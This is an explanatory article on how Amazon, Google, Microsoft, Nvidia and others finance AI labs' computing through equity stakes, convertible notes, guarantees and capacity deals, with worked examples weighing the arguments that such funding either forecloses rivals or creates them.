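# Big-tech compute subsidies and competition among AI labs

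## How large technology companies pay for other firms' AI computing

Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and a few other large companies pay for much of the computing power that other firms use to develop artificial intelligence. They buy shares in AI developers, lend them money, guarantee their debts, give them discounts and reserve capacity for them. The developers promise to spend heavily on the same companies' chips and data centres. The best-known recipients are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

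People who study these deals disagree about how they affect competition. Critics think the money puts developers without such a backer at a disadvantage. Defenders reply that it has created strong rivals to Google and Microsoft that could not have paid for the computing themselves. Others think the real barriers to competition are the scale of the business and the shortage of chips, whoever pays.

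### Why AI developers rent computing power

In the AI industry, "compute" means processing power, mostly from specialised chips in data centres. A language model consists of billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, which chips adjust repeatedly during training as they process an enormous body of text. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on more than 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, according to *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law. The finished model also needs chips to produce each answer, a stage called inference.

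Training and inference both consist of huge numbers of simple calculations that can run at the same time. Ordinary processors handle this kind of work poorly, so developers use graphics processing units (GPUs), such as Nvidia's, or chips designed for AI, such as Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium.

Computing costs are highest for frontier models, which are at or near the best capability available at the time. In April 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the models then in training cost close to $1 billion each, and he expected the cost to reach $5 billion to $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. This was an interested party's forecast, but it shows the rough scale of spending investors had in mind when they signed the early deals.

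Few developers can build their own training clusters, which need land, permits, buildings, power, cooling and very fast networks as well as chips. Microsoft spent $19 billion on capital projects in a single quarter of 2024, nearly all of it on cloud and AI. A lab can avoid that outlay and the wait for construction by renting computing power from a cloud provider, the three largest being Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Renting from these providers was also the only way to use the chips they design, according to FTC staff in January 2025. That restriction has since loosened a little, and Anthropic now leases some Google chips from a separate financing company that bought them.

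Data centres are the cloud provider's product and probably the AI lab's largest input cost, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026). Labs pay this cost to a handful of companies that also have a great deal of money to invest.

### The forms of support

The simplest subsidy is a negotiated discount. Cloud providers cut their list prices for any customer that commits to a long contract. At the time of the FTC study, Google advertised about 56% off certain GPU services for a three-year commitment. The FTC staff found that some partner labs got significantly larger discounts than certain advertised ones. But the staff did not ask what other big customers had negotiated privately, so this finding is only weak evidence of favouritism.

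Cloud credits are vouchers for free use of a provider's computing power or models, usually given to young companies. Their cost to the provider depends on how busy its machines are. If machines would otherwise sit idle, the provider pays for little more than electricity, but if its data centres are full, it also loses the revenue from a paying customer.

Suppliers provide much larger sums when they buy shares in AI labs. In February 2026, OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment, including $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion from Nvidia, along with a partnership with Amazon and a supply of Nvidia computing capacity (*Scaling AI for everyone*, 2026). When Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026, seven of its suppliers bought $26 billion of shares at $83 each (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*). The public paid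 the same price, so the share price itself does not appear to include a subsidy.

A convertible loan starts as debt and can later turn into shares. Amazon invested $8.0 billion in Anthropic's convertible notes between 2023 and 2025, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a Cape Fear Advisors newsletter series based on company filings. The lender's return depends on whether the contract fixes a sum of money or a number of shares. The suppliers' $26 billion bought about 313 million shares at the listing price. Amazon's notes gave it a claim on a fixed 1.84 billion shares, which Cape Fear Advisors (2026) valued at about $152.8 billion at the same price. A lender with a fixed number of shares gains whenever the lab's value rises, and it records those gains long before it receives any cash. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon booked $16.8 billion of pre-tax gains on Anthropic in the first quarter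 of 2026, mostly from an upward revaluation after a funding round and the conversion of some notes.

Broadcom, which designs chips, lets Anthropic pay rent on equipment with notes instead of cash. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, describes the contract, which took effect in March 2026. An Anthropic subsidiary leases the equipment and owes Broadcom a quarterly fee, which Anthropic can cover with up to $42 billion in notes. It cannot draw cash on them. Interest is 9% a year, or 13% during a "breach period", and is added to the debt each quarter. At the lower rate, a $1 billion note left unpaid for four years would grow to about $1.43 billion. The arrangement saves Anthropic cash now, but 9% is not obviously cheap, and whether it is a favour depends on what another lender would have charged.

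Some backers guarantee other firms' payments instead of providing money. Broadcom and Google have agreed to absorb part of the losses if Anthropic or Fluidstack, a data-centre company, stops paying, which makes the debt cheaper and attracts more lenders, according to the research group Epoch AI. The company that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic carries about $35 billion of debt, and Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of it, according to Cape Fear Advisors' reading of the filings. Backers can reduce such promises, as Nvidia did when it cut its backstop for OpenAI from $250 billion to under $120 billion (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia OpenAI backstop halved as 13F reveals its stakes*).

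Finally, a backer can reserve capacity, which may be worth more than a lower price when chips are scarce. In 2020 Microsoft unveiled a supercomputer built exclusively for OpenAI, which Microsoft ranked among the five largest publicly known. In April 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced an agreement with Google and Broadcom for several gigawatts of TPU capacity, starting in 2027. The industry measures data centres by the electricity they draw, and one gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

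In return, labs usually commit to paying a minimum sum whether or not they use the capacity. Anthropic has committed to pay at least $121.3 billion to Google over seven years and $110 billion to Amazon over ten.

### Circular spending, worked through

When an investor buys shares in a company that has also committed to buying the investor's services, the investor's money comes back as payment for those services. FTC staff call this circular spending. At least one company in their study had said publicly that its investment and its cloud contract were separate decisions. Internal documents suggest that the two were linked for several of the companies, and one cloud provider listed the chance of a large cloud commitment first among its strategic reasons for the partnerships.

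In a hypothetical deal, a cloud provider buys $10 billion of new shares in a lab valued at $100 billion, including the new money, so the provider gets 10%. The lab commits $10 billion to the provider's cloud and spends all of it. Serving the lab costs the provider $6 billion in chips, power, buildings and staff.

| | Cloud provider | Lab |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | Pays $10bn for shares, collects $10bn in fees, pays $6bn to serve the lab: $6bn out | Receives $10bn, pays $10bn: no change |
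| Revenue | $10bn of cloud sales | None; it records a $10bn expense |
| Real cost | $6bn of resources | A tenth of the company |
| Shareholding | Gains 10%, priced at $10bn | Earlier owners fall from 100% to 90% |

The provider reports $10 billion of sales and a $4 billion margin, although no outside customer has paid anything. In effect, it has exchanged computing that cost $6 billion for shares priced at $10 billion. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) sharply criticizes this pattern because an investor that is also the supplier profits when the company spends more, whereas an ordinary investor presses the company to keep its costs down.

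That is a real worry about incentives and inflated sales figures, but it does not prove there is a subsidy. If the lab had sold the same 10% stake to a pension fund for $10 billion and rented the same machines from an unconnected cloud company for $10 billion, it would have ended up in the same position without any circular payments.

A compute subsidy, then, is computing power, or money to buy it, on better terms than the recipient could get from an unconnected seller. Where the support takes the form of money, the comparison is with an unconnected investor or lender. For the invented deal the sum looks like this:

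Subsidy = (unconnected cloud's price − price paid for compute) + (price paid for shares − unconnected investor's price)

If another cloud would have charged $12 billion for the same capacity, and other investors would have paid only $9 billion for the shares, the lab has received a subsidy of $3 billion, with $2 billion coming from the computing and $1 billion from the shares. If another cloud would have charged $8 billion and investors would have paid the full $10 billion, the lab has overpaid by $2 billion, perhaps because nobody else could supply the machines in time. The cash flows in the table are the same in both cases.

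Because of its margin, the provider spends only $6 billion, so it breaks even if the shares prove to be worth only that much, and it can afford to pay more for them than a pension fund could. This gives it a motive to subsidise, but only while it has spare machines. If another customer would have paid $10 billion to use them, the deal costs the provider $10 billion in lost revenue. The risk is also smaller than it looks, because the provider keeps the machines if the customer fails. One provider in the FTC study noted internally that it could resell the capacity or use it itself if its partner defaulted.

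Even the $6 billion figure is uncertain, because much of it is the cost of chips, and a chip's yearly cost depends on how many years its owner expects to use it. In *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap*, Kshirsagar and Chen (2026) argue that accounting practices may be hiding the true cost of keeping this infrastructure up to date, and they want companies to disclose their replacement cycles.

The trade publication Capacity also sets out a reasonable defence of circular deals: advanced chips are scarce and data centres are very expensive, so buyers and suppliers tie finance to long-term orders simply to lock in supply. Which reading fits a given deal depends on the two outside prices in the formula, and third parties can rarely see even the inside prices. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, complained in June 2026 that companies often disclose the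 terms of such arrangements poorly (Quartz, 2026).

### What "independent" can mean

People who disagree about whether labs such as Anthropic and OpenAI are independent often mean different things by "independent".

A lab is independent in ownership if no cloud provider or chip maker owns it, though such a company may hold shares in it. Both labs meet this definition. Amazon and Google together hold 28% of Anthropic, but in a class of stock without votes. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the holders of this class as "primarily strategic business partners."

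A lab has independence of supply if it could move its computing to another provider. A lab that no other company owns can still lack this independence if one provider has exclusive rights to supply its computing or if its software runs only on that provider's chips. OpenAI depended on Microsoft in this way for years, until the two renegotiated their contract in April 2026.

Anthropic competes with its backers for customers but also relies on them to sell its models. Google sells its Gemini models, and Amazon its Nova models, to many of the customers Anthropic wants. But about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through the cloud providers' own marketplaces, according to Lichtenberg's account of the prospectus.

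### The FTC study and its limits

Until Anthropic published its contracts in October 2026, the FTC staff study was the best source on the private terms of these deals, and for some of them it still is. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency make companies answer questions even when it is not pursuing a case. In January 2024 it sent orders under that section to Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI. The orders covered three partnerships (Microsoft-OpenAI, Amazon-Anthropic and Google-Anthropic), which the agency chose because press reports suggested they were the largest.

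The FTC asked for the agreements and the reasons behind them, evidence of each company's influence over its partner, internal analyses of the effect on competition, and documents about competition for inputs such as chips. The companies supplied material through September 2024. Staff added public information up to January 2025, when the report came out.

The staff report is strong evidence that certain terms existed, but much weaker evidence of how common they were, since staff had to protect trade secrets and often wrote only that "at least one" partnership contained a given clause. Staff also sent no orders to rival labs, startups or specialist AI clouds (newer firms, such as CoreWeave, that mainly rent out AI chips), so the companies most likely to have been harmed gave no evidence. The report contains no formal legal or economic analysis and no finding on whether anyone broke the law.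 Its views are those of the staff and not necessarily those of the commissioners.

The study is also out of date. At the time, Microsoft had reportedly invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic and Google $2.55 billion, also according to public reports. By November 2026, Amazon and Google had together invested roughly $51 billion in Anthropic.

### Who funds whom in late 2026

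The stakes below are shares of the whole company. The amounts are what each investor has paid or promised, not what its holding is worth, and they exclude the labs' spending commitments.

| Lab | Investor | Stake | Money | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amazon | 14.6% (November 2026) | About $18bn paid | Lichtenberg |
| Anthropic | Google | 13.4% (November 2026) | About $33bn, including $10bn at the listing | Lichtenberg |
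| OpenAI | Microsoft | About 23% (estimate, March 2026) | $13.75bn by October 2024 | Siegler; FTC |
| OpenAI | SoftBank | About 13% (March 2026) | $64.6bn once all instalments are in | Siegler |
| OpenAI | Amazon | About 5% (August 2026) | $50bn paid | Financial Times |
| OpenAI | Nvidia | About 4% (estimate, March 2026) | $30bn promised in February 2026 | Siegler |

*Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI* (Siegler, 2026) derives the March estimates from funding rounds and filings. They are rougher than the Anthropic figures, which come from a prospectus. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, is listed because of its size. The figure for Amazon's stake in OpenAI comes from a Financial Times report of 1 August 2026, relayed by 张 in *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic*. Amazon had made $35 billion of its $50 billion investment conditional on milestones such as a stock market listing, but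 paid the full amount even though OpenAI had met none of them.

Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have now each invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. As recently as April 2026, *The End of the Foundation Model Era* described two blocs, with Microsoft behind OpenAI and Amazon and Google behind Anthropic. Amazon has since put more money into OpenAI than into Anthropic, and Microsoft and Nvidia bought Anthropic shares at the listing, as did AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC.

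Headline totals for all these deals combined are questionable. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) points out that totals above $800 billion add signed contracts to announcements and letters of intent. Nvidia's much-publicised $100 billion deal with OpenAI, for example, was only a letter of intent, and it stalled in the same month Nvidia agreed to the $30 billion share purchase.

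Less is known about smaller developers. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026), the broadest public map, draws on more than 13,000 documents and links about 9,700 organisations. Its coverage is densest around the large model makers and it cannot include undisclosed deals, so a small lab with no backer on the map may still have one.

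## The case that the funding tilts the field

Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Joe Biden and launched its study of the AI partnerships, fears that a few gatekeepers could decide which AI companies succeed. In an interview with the economist Paul Krugman (2026), *Lina Khan on AI and More*, she divides the industry into layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. A company that dominates one layer can favour its own products in the next, as she argues Google did with its reviews, maps and travel services in search results. The FTC was hearing similar concerns about Nvidia and the large cloud companies in AI.

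The worry is bipartisan. Gail Slater, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Donald Trump, argued in a September 2025 speech, *Winning the Race in Artificial Intelligence Through Real Competition*, that antitrust authorities may properly examine conduct that cuts rivals off from key inputs or distribution. The speech dealt mostly with data and did not discuss the funding deals. Slater has since raised a concern closer to those deals, quoted in *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026), about a dominant cloud provider that favours its own AI through "pricing advantages, preferential access to compute, bundling, or technical integration".

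Two other critics go further. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argued in 2025 that "the house always wins", because cloud companies collect fees whichever AI products succeed. In *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays* (2026), Sharma, an independent economist who also runs the advocacy group NextGen Competition, argues that the authorities should make the companies give up their shares in one another.

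These critics often make several claims at once, about harm to different groups. Favoured access, higher costs and rivals' greater funds would hurt labs without a backer. Lock-in and leaked secrets would mainly hurt the lab that took the money, along with smaller cloud companies. Weaker competition between a backer and its lab would hurt their customers. Evidence for one claim may therefore do little to support the others.

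### When a backer gains by refusing a rival

The most serious accusation is input foreclosure, in which a backer denies a rival lab computing power, or supplies it on worse terms, to help a lab it partly owns. The backer loses a sale if it refuses, so refusing makes commercial sense only if its stake in the favored lab gains more than the sale was worth.

Suppose a cloud provider owns a share *s* of lab A, and lab B wants to buy a dollar's worth of compute. Selling it would earn the provider a margin *m*. If the provider refuses, B serves fewer customers or trains a weaker model, and loses business. A fraction *d* of that business moves to A. Let *v* be the profit A would make, per dollar of compute refused, if all of B's lost business moved to it. A's profit then rises by *d* × *v*, and the provider's share of the increase is *s* × *d* × *v*. Refusal pays if

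*s* × *d* × *v* > *m*

A 14% stake is close to what Amazon and Google each hold in Anthropic. If, for illustration, 30% of B's lost business moves to A and *v* is 50 cents, a provider with that stake gains 0.14 × 0.3 × $0.50, or 2.1 cents.

If the provider has spare machines and would have earned 40 cents on each dollar B spent, refusing B is a bad mistake, because even a provider that owned all of A would gain only 15 cents. The formula leaves out the cloud sales that A's new customers bring back if A rents from the same provider. At the same margin and the same amount of compute per customer, those sales recover only 30% of the loss, or 12 cents.

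The result changes when the data centres are full, because the provider can rent B's machines to the next customer in the queue. If that customer offers 98 cents for each dollar B would have paid, the provider loses 2 cents by turning B away and gains 2.1. The profit is only about $1 million on $1 billion of compute, and the risk of annoying other customers could easily outweigh it. But the provider can now choose between customers at almost no cost, so even a slight preference may determine who gets the machines.

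The calculation holds if that next customer is a bank, but if it is another lab that competes with A, the provider has only replaced one of A's rivals with another. A also needs machines to serve the customers who leave B, and in a shortage it may not have them. Scarcity therefore lowers *m* but can also lower *d*, and the foreclosure argument is strongest when B's machines go to A.

Refusing to sell compute to a rival does much less harm if the rival can buy it elsewhere. If B replaces 90% of the refused compute at the same price, it loses only a tenth of the business, and the provider's gain shrinks to about 0.2 cents. Barnett (2026), who sees little basis for antitrust intervention at this stage, argues that developers typically deal with several platforms and that this reduces the risk of foreclosure. That argument is good while other providers have spare capacity, but weaker when they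 are all full or when B's software runs well only on the refusing provider's chips.

A backer with its own model, such as Google with Gemini or Amazon with Nova, has a stronger motive because it keeps all the profit from any customer it wins. If the backer's own model picks up another 20% of B's lost business, and all of that lost business would also be worth 50 cents per dollar refused, the backer gains another 10 cents, for a total of 12.1 cents.

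| Situation | Gain per dollar refused | Margin lost | Does refusal pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare machines | 2.1 cents | 40 cents | No |
| Full data centres, next customer pays 98 cents | 2.1 cents | 2 cents | Barely |
| Full, and B replaces 90% elsewhere | 0.2 cents | 2 cents | No |
| Full, and the backer has its own model | 12.1 cents | 2 cents | Yes |
| Spare machines, and the backer has its own model | 12.1 cents | 40 cents | No |

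In this example, most of the backer's motive comes from having its own model, so Sharma's remedy of unwinding the shareholdings would leave most of that motive in place. The arithmetic better fits Slater's example of a cloud provider that favours its own AI products.

When a cloud provider owns stakes in more than one lab, the danger shifts towards labs that have no backer. Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and about 5% of OpenAI, so refusing to supply either would damage one investment to help the other. A third lab doesn't have that protection. If Amazon refused to supply it and 30% of its lost business went to each of the other two, Amazon would gain about 2.9 cents per dollar refused, with *v* still at 50 cents.

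### Raising rivals' costs

A backer can charge a rival lab more, deliver its machines later or offer it older chips, and still keep most of the revenue from the sale. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. It is more plausible than refusing to sell at all because the backer gives up less.

The same formula gives a rough estimate of how much the provider would raise B's price. For each dollar of compute it sells B, the provider forgoes 2.1 cents of gains through A, so it has reason to count that amount as an extra cost of serving B. A monopolist facing a straight-line demand curve passes on half of any extra cost, so it would add about one cent to the price. If the provider also has its own model in the market, it would add about six cents, or $60 million a year for a lab that spends $1 billion on computing. If B can get the same machines at the old price from a cloud company with no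 stake in A, the provider can't raise its price without losing the sale.

A discount for the favoured lab can also unintentionally raise other labs' costs. Cheap compute encourages A to reserve more machines, which leaves fewer for everyone else and pushes up the price. According to FTC staff, an employee of one cloud provider complained internally that a few large customers with steep discounts were hoarding scarce GPUs. This effect depends on a fixed supply of machines, and if the provider can add more, A's discount doesn't change B's bill. B still faces a competitor with lower costs, but A's customers may benefit from those lower costs.

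### Lock-in and the smaller clouds

A lab's minimum spending commitment to its backer is one form of lock-in. FTC staff found others: more than one of the partnerships restricted the lab's dealings with other companies, and moving software from one type of AI chip to another could take a long time.

A minimum spending commitment can shut out a cheaper supplier completely. Suppose a lab has committed to spend $10 billion on its backer's cloud this year and has spent $8 billion so far. A smaller cloud company offers to do the next $2 billion of work for $1.5 billion. The lab would still owe its backer the remaining $2 billion, so accepting the offer would add $1.5 billion to its costs, and any price above zero would leave it worse off.

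This is customer foreclosure, in which a company's rivals lose access to buyers instead of inputs. *Monopolization in Generative AI Market*, by Slawson, treats both customer and input foreclosure as ways for firms that already dominate chips, cloud computing or operating systems to take over AI as well. ProMarket, a competition-policy site, argues that tying investment to cloud spending puts cloud companies without giant balance sheets at a disadvantage. This harms labs with no backer indirectly, because a smaller cloud that cannot win the largest customers may never grow enough to offer everyone else good terms. The AI Now Institute points to CoreWeave, which had heavy debts when it went public in 2025 and depended almost entirely on large technology companies such as Microsoft.

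Sharma adds evidence of motive from documents unsealed in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, doubted that a breakthrough was near but still had a reason to invest: "my worst case scenario is having them ditch Azure for AWS". (Azure is Microsoft's cloud and AWS is Amazon's.) Sharma reads this as Microsoft building a moat around its cloud business. It also shows that Microsoft feared losing OpenAI to a competitor, as we would expect in a competitive market.

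A minimum purchase commitment constrains a lab only while the lab needs less compute than it promised to buy. A lab that needs more compares prices for the additional compute. The risk is greatest if demand is lower than expected during a long contract, such as Anthropic's seven-year commitment to Google.

Open Markets Institute's *The Corner Newsletter* (2026) argues that cloud companies' proprietary chips will make it even harder for customers to switch providers. It cites a UK competition authority finding that fewer than 1% of cloud customers switch each year. That figure covers cloud customers in general, though, and some may stay because they are satisfied. A large lab can also add a second supplier without leaving the first.

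### What a backer learns

According to FTC staff, the information labs share with their backers can include the models themselves, the methods used to develop them, confidential plans for new chips, and figures on customers' usage and revenue. One provider described this information as a "multi-year crystal ball into the future needs of AI infrastructure".

That remark could just describe a supplier planning its data centres. In another, more worrying internal document, a provider said that it could not wait for its own models to mature, and that a partnership would help it "more quickly learn the 'art'" of refining such models. A lab has less reason to invest in new methods if it expects its backer to use them in a competing product.

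However, the lab agreed to share this information and presumably got something in return. The sharing harms competition only if the information reaches the people who build the backer's own models while it is still useful, and if the lab had no available partner that would have asked for less. FTC staff did not settle how providers pass information between their cloud, investment and AI teams. A lab that only rents machines probably shares less, so this claim has little bearing on labs without a backer.

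### Softer competition from partial ownership

A company that owns part of a competitor has less reason to compete with it. Suppose Google would earn $50 of profit from a business customer choosing between Gemini and Claude. If Google raises its price and the customer leaves, there is a 30% chance that the customer goes to Anthropic, which would also earn $50. With a 14% stake, Google gets back 0.14 × 0.3 × $50, or $2.10 on average. Losing the customer therefore costs Google $47.90 instead of $50, so it has slightly less reason to keep its price down.

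The effect is about 4% of the margin. It grows if customers see the two products as close substitutes, and it disappears if the managers who set Gemini's prices ignore the value of the investment. It applies only to Google, because the shareholding gives Anthropic's managers no financial reason to compete less hard with Google. They would need another reason, such as a backer's influence over their decisions or the fear of losing computing power. Sharma thinks minority stakes "quietly align incentives". Khan is more cautious, saying the FTC wanted to find out whether the investments gave existing monopolists "outsized control" over important competitive decisions.

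Khan sees another conflict of interest in the cloud business. A company that sells computing power may not want AI models to need less of it. She points to DeepSeek, a Chinese lab that shocked Silicon Valley with a model that rivalled American ones but used computing power far more efficiently. The AI Now Institute shares her distrust of the companies but disagrees about the incentive. It expects cheaper models to increase demand so much that cloud providers gain anyway. Who is right depends on how strongly users respond to price. If halving the compute behind each answer more than doubles the number of answers people want, total demand for compute rises and Khan's conflict of interest largely goes away.

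### The deep pocket

At an FTC event in January 2024, a journalist described a startup that had raised money for an idea and then found OpenAI, with $13 billion of funding, pursuing the same one. The startup's complaint was, "How are we supposed to compete against that?" Economists call this the deep-pocket problem, in which a firm with plenty of money can outlast an equally efficient firm that cannot borrow.

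Suppose two labs with equally good products and equal costs each lose $1 billion a year in a price war. One has $3 billion and cannot raise more, while the other has a backer that will cover its losses for a decade. After three years the first lab closes. The survivor has also lost $3 billion, but if it can then raise prices enough to earn an extra $1 billion a year, it recovers the money in another three years.

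A richer lab can profit from driving out a rival with a price war only if two things are true. First, no new competitor enters while the richer lab is recovering its losses. Second, something keeps the rival from borrowing. If lenders knew the rival was just as efficient, they could profitably fund it through the price war, and the richer lab would have little reason to start one. The argument therefore assumes that lenders either cannot tell an efficient lab under attack from an inefficient one or stay away because they expect the attack. That is plausible in AI, where costs come years before revenue and outsiders struggle to judge unfinished research.

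A richer firm could tilt the field without intending any harm. The AI Now Institute argues that large companies can withstand short-term losses while they try out one product after another. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, expects a similar effect in a crash, when dominant firms could absorb weaker rivals.

The deep-pocket argument applies equally to any large source of money, such as a sovereign wealth fund. But a cloud provider with idle machines can fund a lab's losses more cheaply than other investors can, because it earns a margin when the lab spends the money on its cloud services.

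### What concentrated supply would cost

Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, examine what happens to the rest of the economy if AI suppliers have market power. Their model has a single foreign supplier that charges each firm an access fee, φ, and a further fee for every unit of AI it uses. Each firm also pays a fixed domestic licence fee, *F*. New firms enter until they can only just cover their fixed costs, so the number of firms is

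*N* = [(μ − 1)/μ] × α*Y* / (*F* + φ)

Here α*Y* is what consumers spend on the sector and μ is the ratio of price to the cost of producing one more unit. If the access fee equals the licence fee and incomes stay the same, half the firms disappear. With an illustrative elasticity of substitution of 4 between their products, losing half the variety hurts consumers as much as a 26% price rise in that sector, even if no individual price changes.

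The usage fee does harm by raising the cost of each product. Workers who lost their jobs to cheap AI can lose again when the supplier raises its price, because a small increase makes the goods they buy more expensive but does not lead firms to hire them back. Capping only one fee does not solve the problem, because the supplier can raise the other.

Athey and Scott Morton do not analyse labs' funding or computing deals. They warn in their introduction that newcomers risk being shut out where AI suppliers also control distribution channels or vital data, but their model assumes the monopoly from the outset. They also caution that cutting a supplier's profits too hard could weaken its incentive to innovate. Their analysis supports the critics only if backers' money leaves fewer competing AI suppliers than there would otherwise be. If the money instead pays for an additional strong competitor,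 the same reasoning supports the funding.

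## The case that the funding creates rivals

Jonathan Barnett, a law professor at the University of Southern California, thinks OpenAI might still be a little-known startup if Microsoft had not paid for its computing. In *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem* (2026), he argues that deals of this kind lower the barriers to entering the AI market. He calls the analysis "inherently tentative", and it covers events only through December 2025, before the largest deals.

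### The financing gap

A lab that wants to build a frontier model must spend billions before it knows whether anyone will buy the result. Venture capital funds may refuse to risk so much on one company, and a firm without revenue can rarely sell shares on the stock market. According to Barnett, that left the large technology companies as the remaining source of funding, and OpenAI may have been unable to enter the market without Microsoft's money.

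Barnett's list of funding rounds gives this argument some support. Microsoft and one other investor supplied OpenAI's $1 billion round in 2019, and Microsoft was the only investor in the $10 billion round of 2023. By 2024, 15 investors had joined a $6.6 billion round. A round with a single investor doesn't prove that nobody else was willing to invest, because Microsoft may have wanted the deal to itself. But the pattern fits a financing gap that lasted until about 2023 and then narrowed. By November 2026, the public was buying Anthropic's shares at the same price its suppliers paid. The argument therefore explains how the labs got started better than it explains why OpenAI needed $50 billion from Amazon in 2026.

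Barnett also thinks a financing problem was behind two deals in 2024. Microsoft hired the founders and senior staff of the model developer Inflection AI, and Google did the same at the chatbot company Character.AI. But Inflection is weak evidence that big-tech funding creates rivals, because Microsoft had already joined a $1.3 billion funding round for the company in 2023, and that money did not keep it going as an independent rival.

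Barnett argues that critics must name a realistic alternative that would have financed OpenAI as quickly. Otherwise they commit what the economist Harold Demsetz called the "nirvana fallacy" by comparing a real arrangement with an ideal one. The demand is fair, but defenders of the funding have not shown that no such alternative existed.

### Why a supplier can carry the risk

A cloud provider can finance a lab's machines more cheaply than a bank can because it has a better use for them if the lab fails. Suppose a lab needs $10 billion of machines for a year and has a 20% chance of collapsing without paying. A bank that seized the machines might sell them for 40% of their cost. Ignoring the normal cost of money, the bank would need to charge 15% interest to break even. A cloud provider that could put the machines to work for other customers might recover 90% of their cost and so break even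 at 2.5%.

The cheaper loan subsidizes the lab at no cost to the provider, because the savings come from wasting less when a lab fails.

The advantage disappears if the lab fails because demand for AI has collapsed. The provider's other customers would then want fewer machines too. If the provider recovered only 40%, it would need the same 15% as the bank.

A supplier may also judge a lab better than a bank can, since it can see how much computing the lab uses. But the supplier gains when the lab spends more. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* describes a loop in which the backer's money makes larger training runs possible, and the rising cost of training then helps justify a higher valuation in the next funding round.

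Barnett thinks backers are mainly hedging, because nobody knows which part of the AI industry will make the profits. IBM pioneered the personal computer, but Intel and Microsoft ended up with most of the value. Barnett counts 648 AI firms that 13 large technology companies invested in between July 2019 and December 2025. That total adds up each company's own tally, so it counts Anthropic three times, because Alphabet, Amazon and Salesforce all invested in it. Microsoft's count is also unclear, since the article gives both 25 firms and about 96. Still, model developers such as Cohere, Mistral and AI21 each had several of these companies as investors, so the support reaches beyond OpenAI and Anthropic, though a count of firms doesn't show how much support these other developers received.

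### Rivals to their own backers

Defenders point out that the labs compete with the companies that fund them. This was less obvious in December 2023, when ITIF, a technology-policy think tank, argued in *Comments to the UK's Competition and Markets Authority on Microsoft's Partnership* that the OpenAI deal removed no competitor because Microsoft had no comparable model. ITIF cited a report that Microsoft had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on its own AI projects with little success. By June 2025, according to Barnett, OpenAI was reportedly selling ChatGPT to businesses at a discount that drew customers away from Microsoft.

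Google faces the same kind of competition, including from Anthropic, which it has helped fund. In September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta, who had ruled that Google illegally monopolised online search, found the market for generative AI "highly competitive". He saw no clear lead for Google's models and noted that rivals including Anthropic and OpenAI "have access to a lot of capital", as Tech Policy Press reported.

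Sales figures also support this case. At the end of 2025, Google had 21% of the revenue from selling software developers access to AI models, while Anthropic and OpenAI together had 67%, according to an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures cited by PPC Land. Critics can use the same estimate, because it leaves only 12% for all other companies.

### Backers that bid against one another

A lab with only one possible backer has to accept that backer's terms. In the hypothetical deal described earlier, the cloud provider spent $6 billion to supply compute priced at $10 billion. If a second provider has idle machines and the same costs, it can offer the compute for $9 billion, the first can respond with $8 billion, and so on until the price approaches $6 billion. The lab then pays little more than the provider's cost because suppliers compete for its business, as they would for any large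 customer.

OpenAI has used this kind of leverage. Microsoft was its exclusive cloud provider until January 2025, when it settled for a right of first refusal. It gave that up in October. Meanwhile, OpenAI signed deals with Oracle, CoreWeave and Google. Barnett attributes the labs' bargaining power to scarce talent, which the cloud companies need and cannot easily replace.

Anthropic has also presented its backers and OpenAI's as rivals. In early 2025 it told Judge Mehta that losing Google's investment would give OpenAI and Microsoft an advantage, according to GZERO Media. That rivalry is less clear now that Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia own shares in both labs. Providers' bidding for labs also depends on spare capacity. When every data centre is full, a provider has little reason to cut its price, and a small lab may attract no bids.

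### Competition for Nvidia

A large lab's orders can help Google's and Amazon's chips compete with Nvidia's. Designing a chip and writing its software costs about the same whether the company makes a few or many. If that cost were $2 billion, it would add $10,000 to each of 200,000 chips but only $1,000 to each of 2 million. A demanding customer also finds faults in the software that smaller customers would otherwise run into.

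Anthropic plays this role for both companies. In its 2024 agreement with Amazon it promised to use Amazon's chips for future models, and it has since ordered several gigawatts of Google's TPUs. Other labs benefit if they can rent the improved chips, or if Nvidia responds by cutting prices, but they gain nothing in the short run if Anthropic takes most of the supply.

### The gain from closer ties

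Another reason economists expect benefits when a supplier and its customer work closely together is that cooperation can reduce double marginalisation. This happens when both firms have some market power and each adds its own profit margin, making the final price higher than even a single monopolist would choose.

Suppose compute costs a provider $2 per unit, and a lab uses one unit for each unit of AI service it sells. At a price of *P* dollars, customers buy (10 − *P*) million units. The provider earns the most by charging the lab $6 per unit, and the lab then charges customers $8 and sells 2 million units. If one company owned both, it would charge customers $6 instead of $8 and sell 4 million units. Combined profit would rise from $12 million to $16 million.

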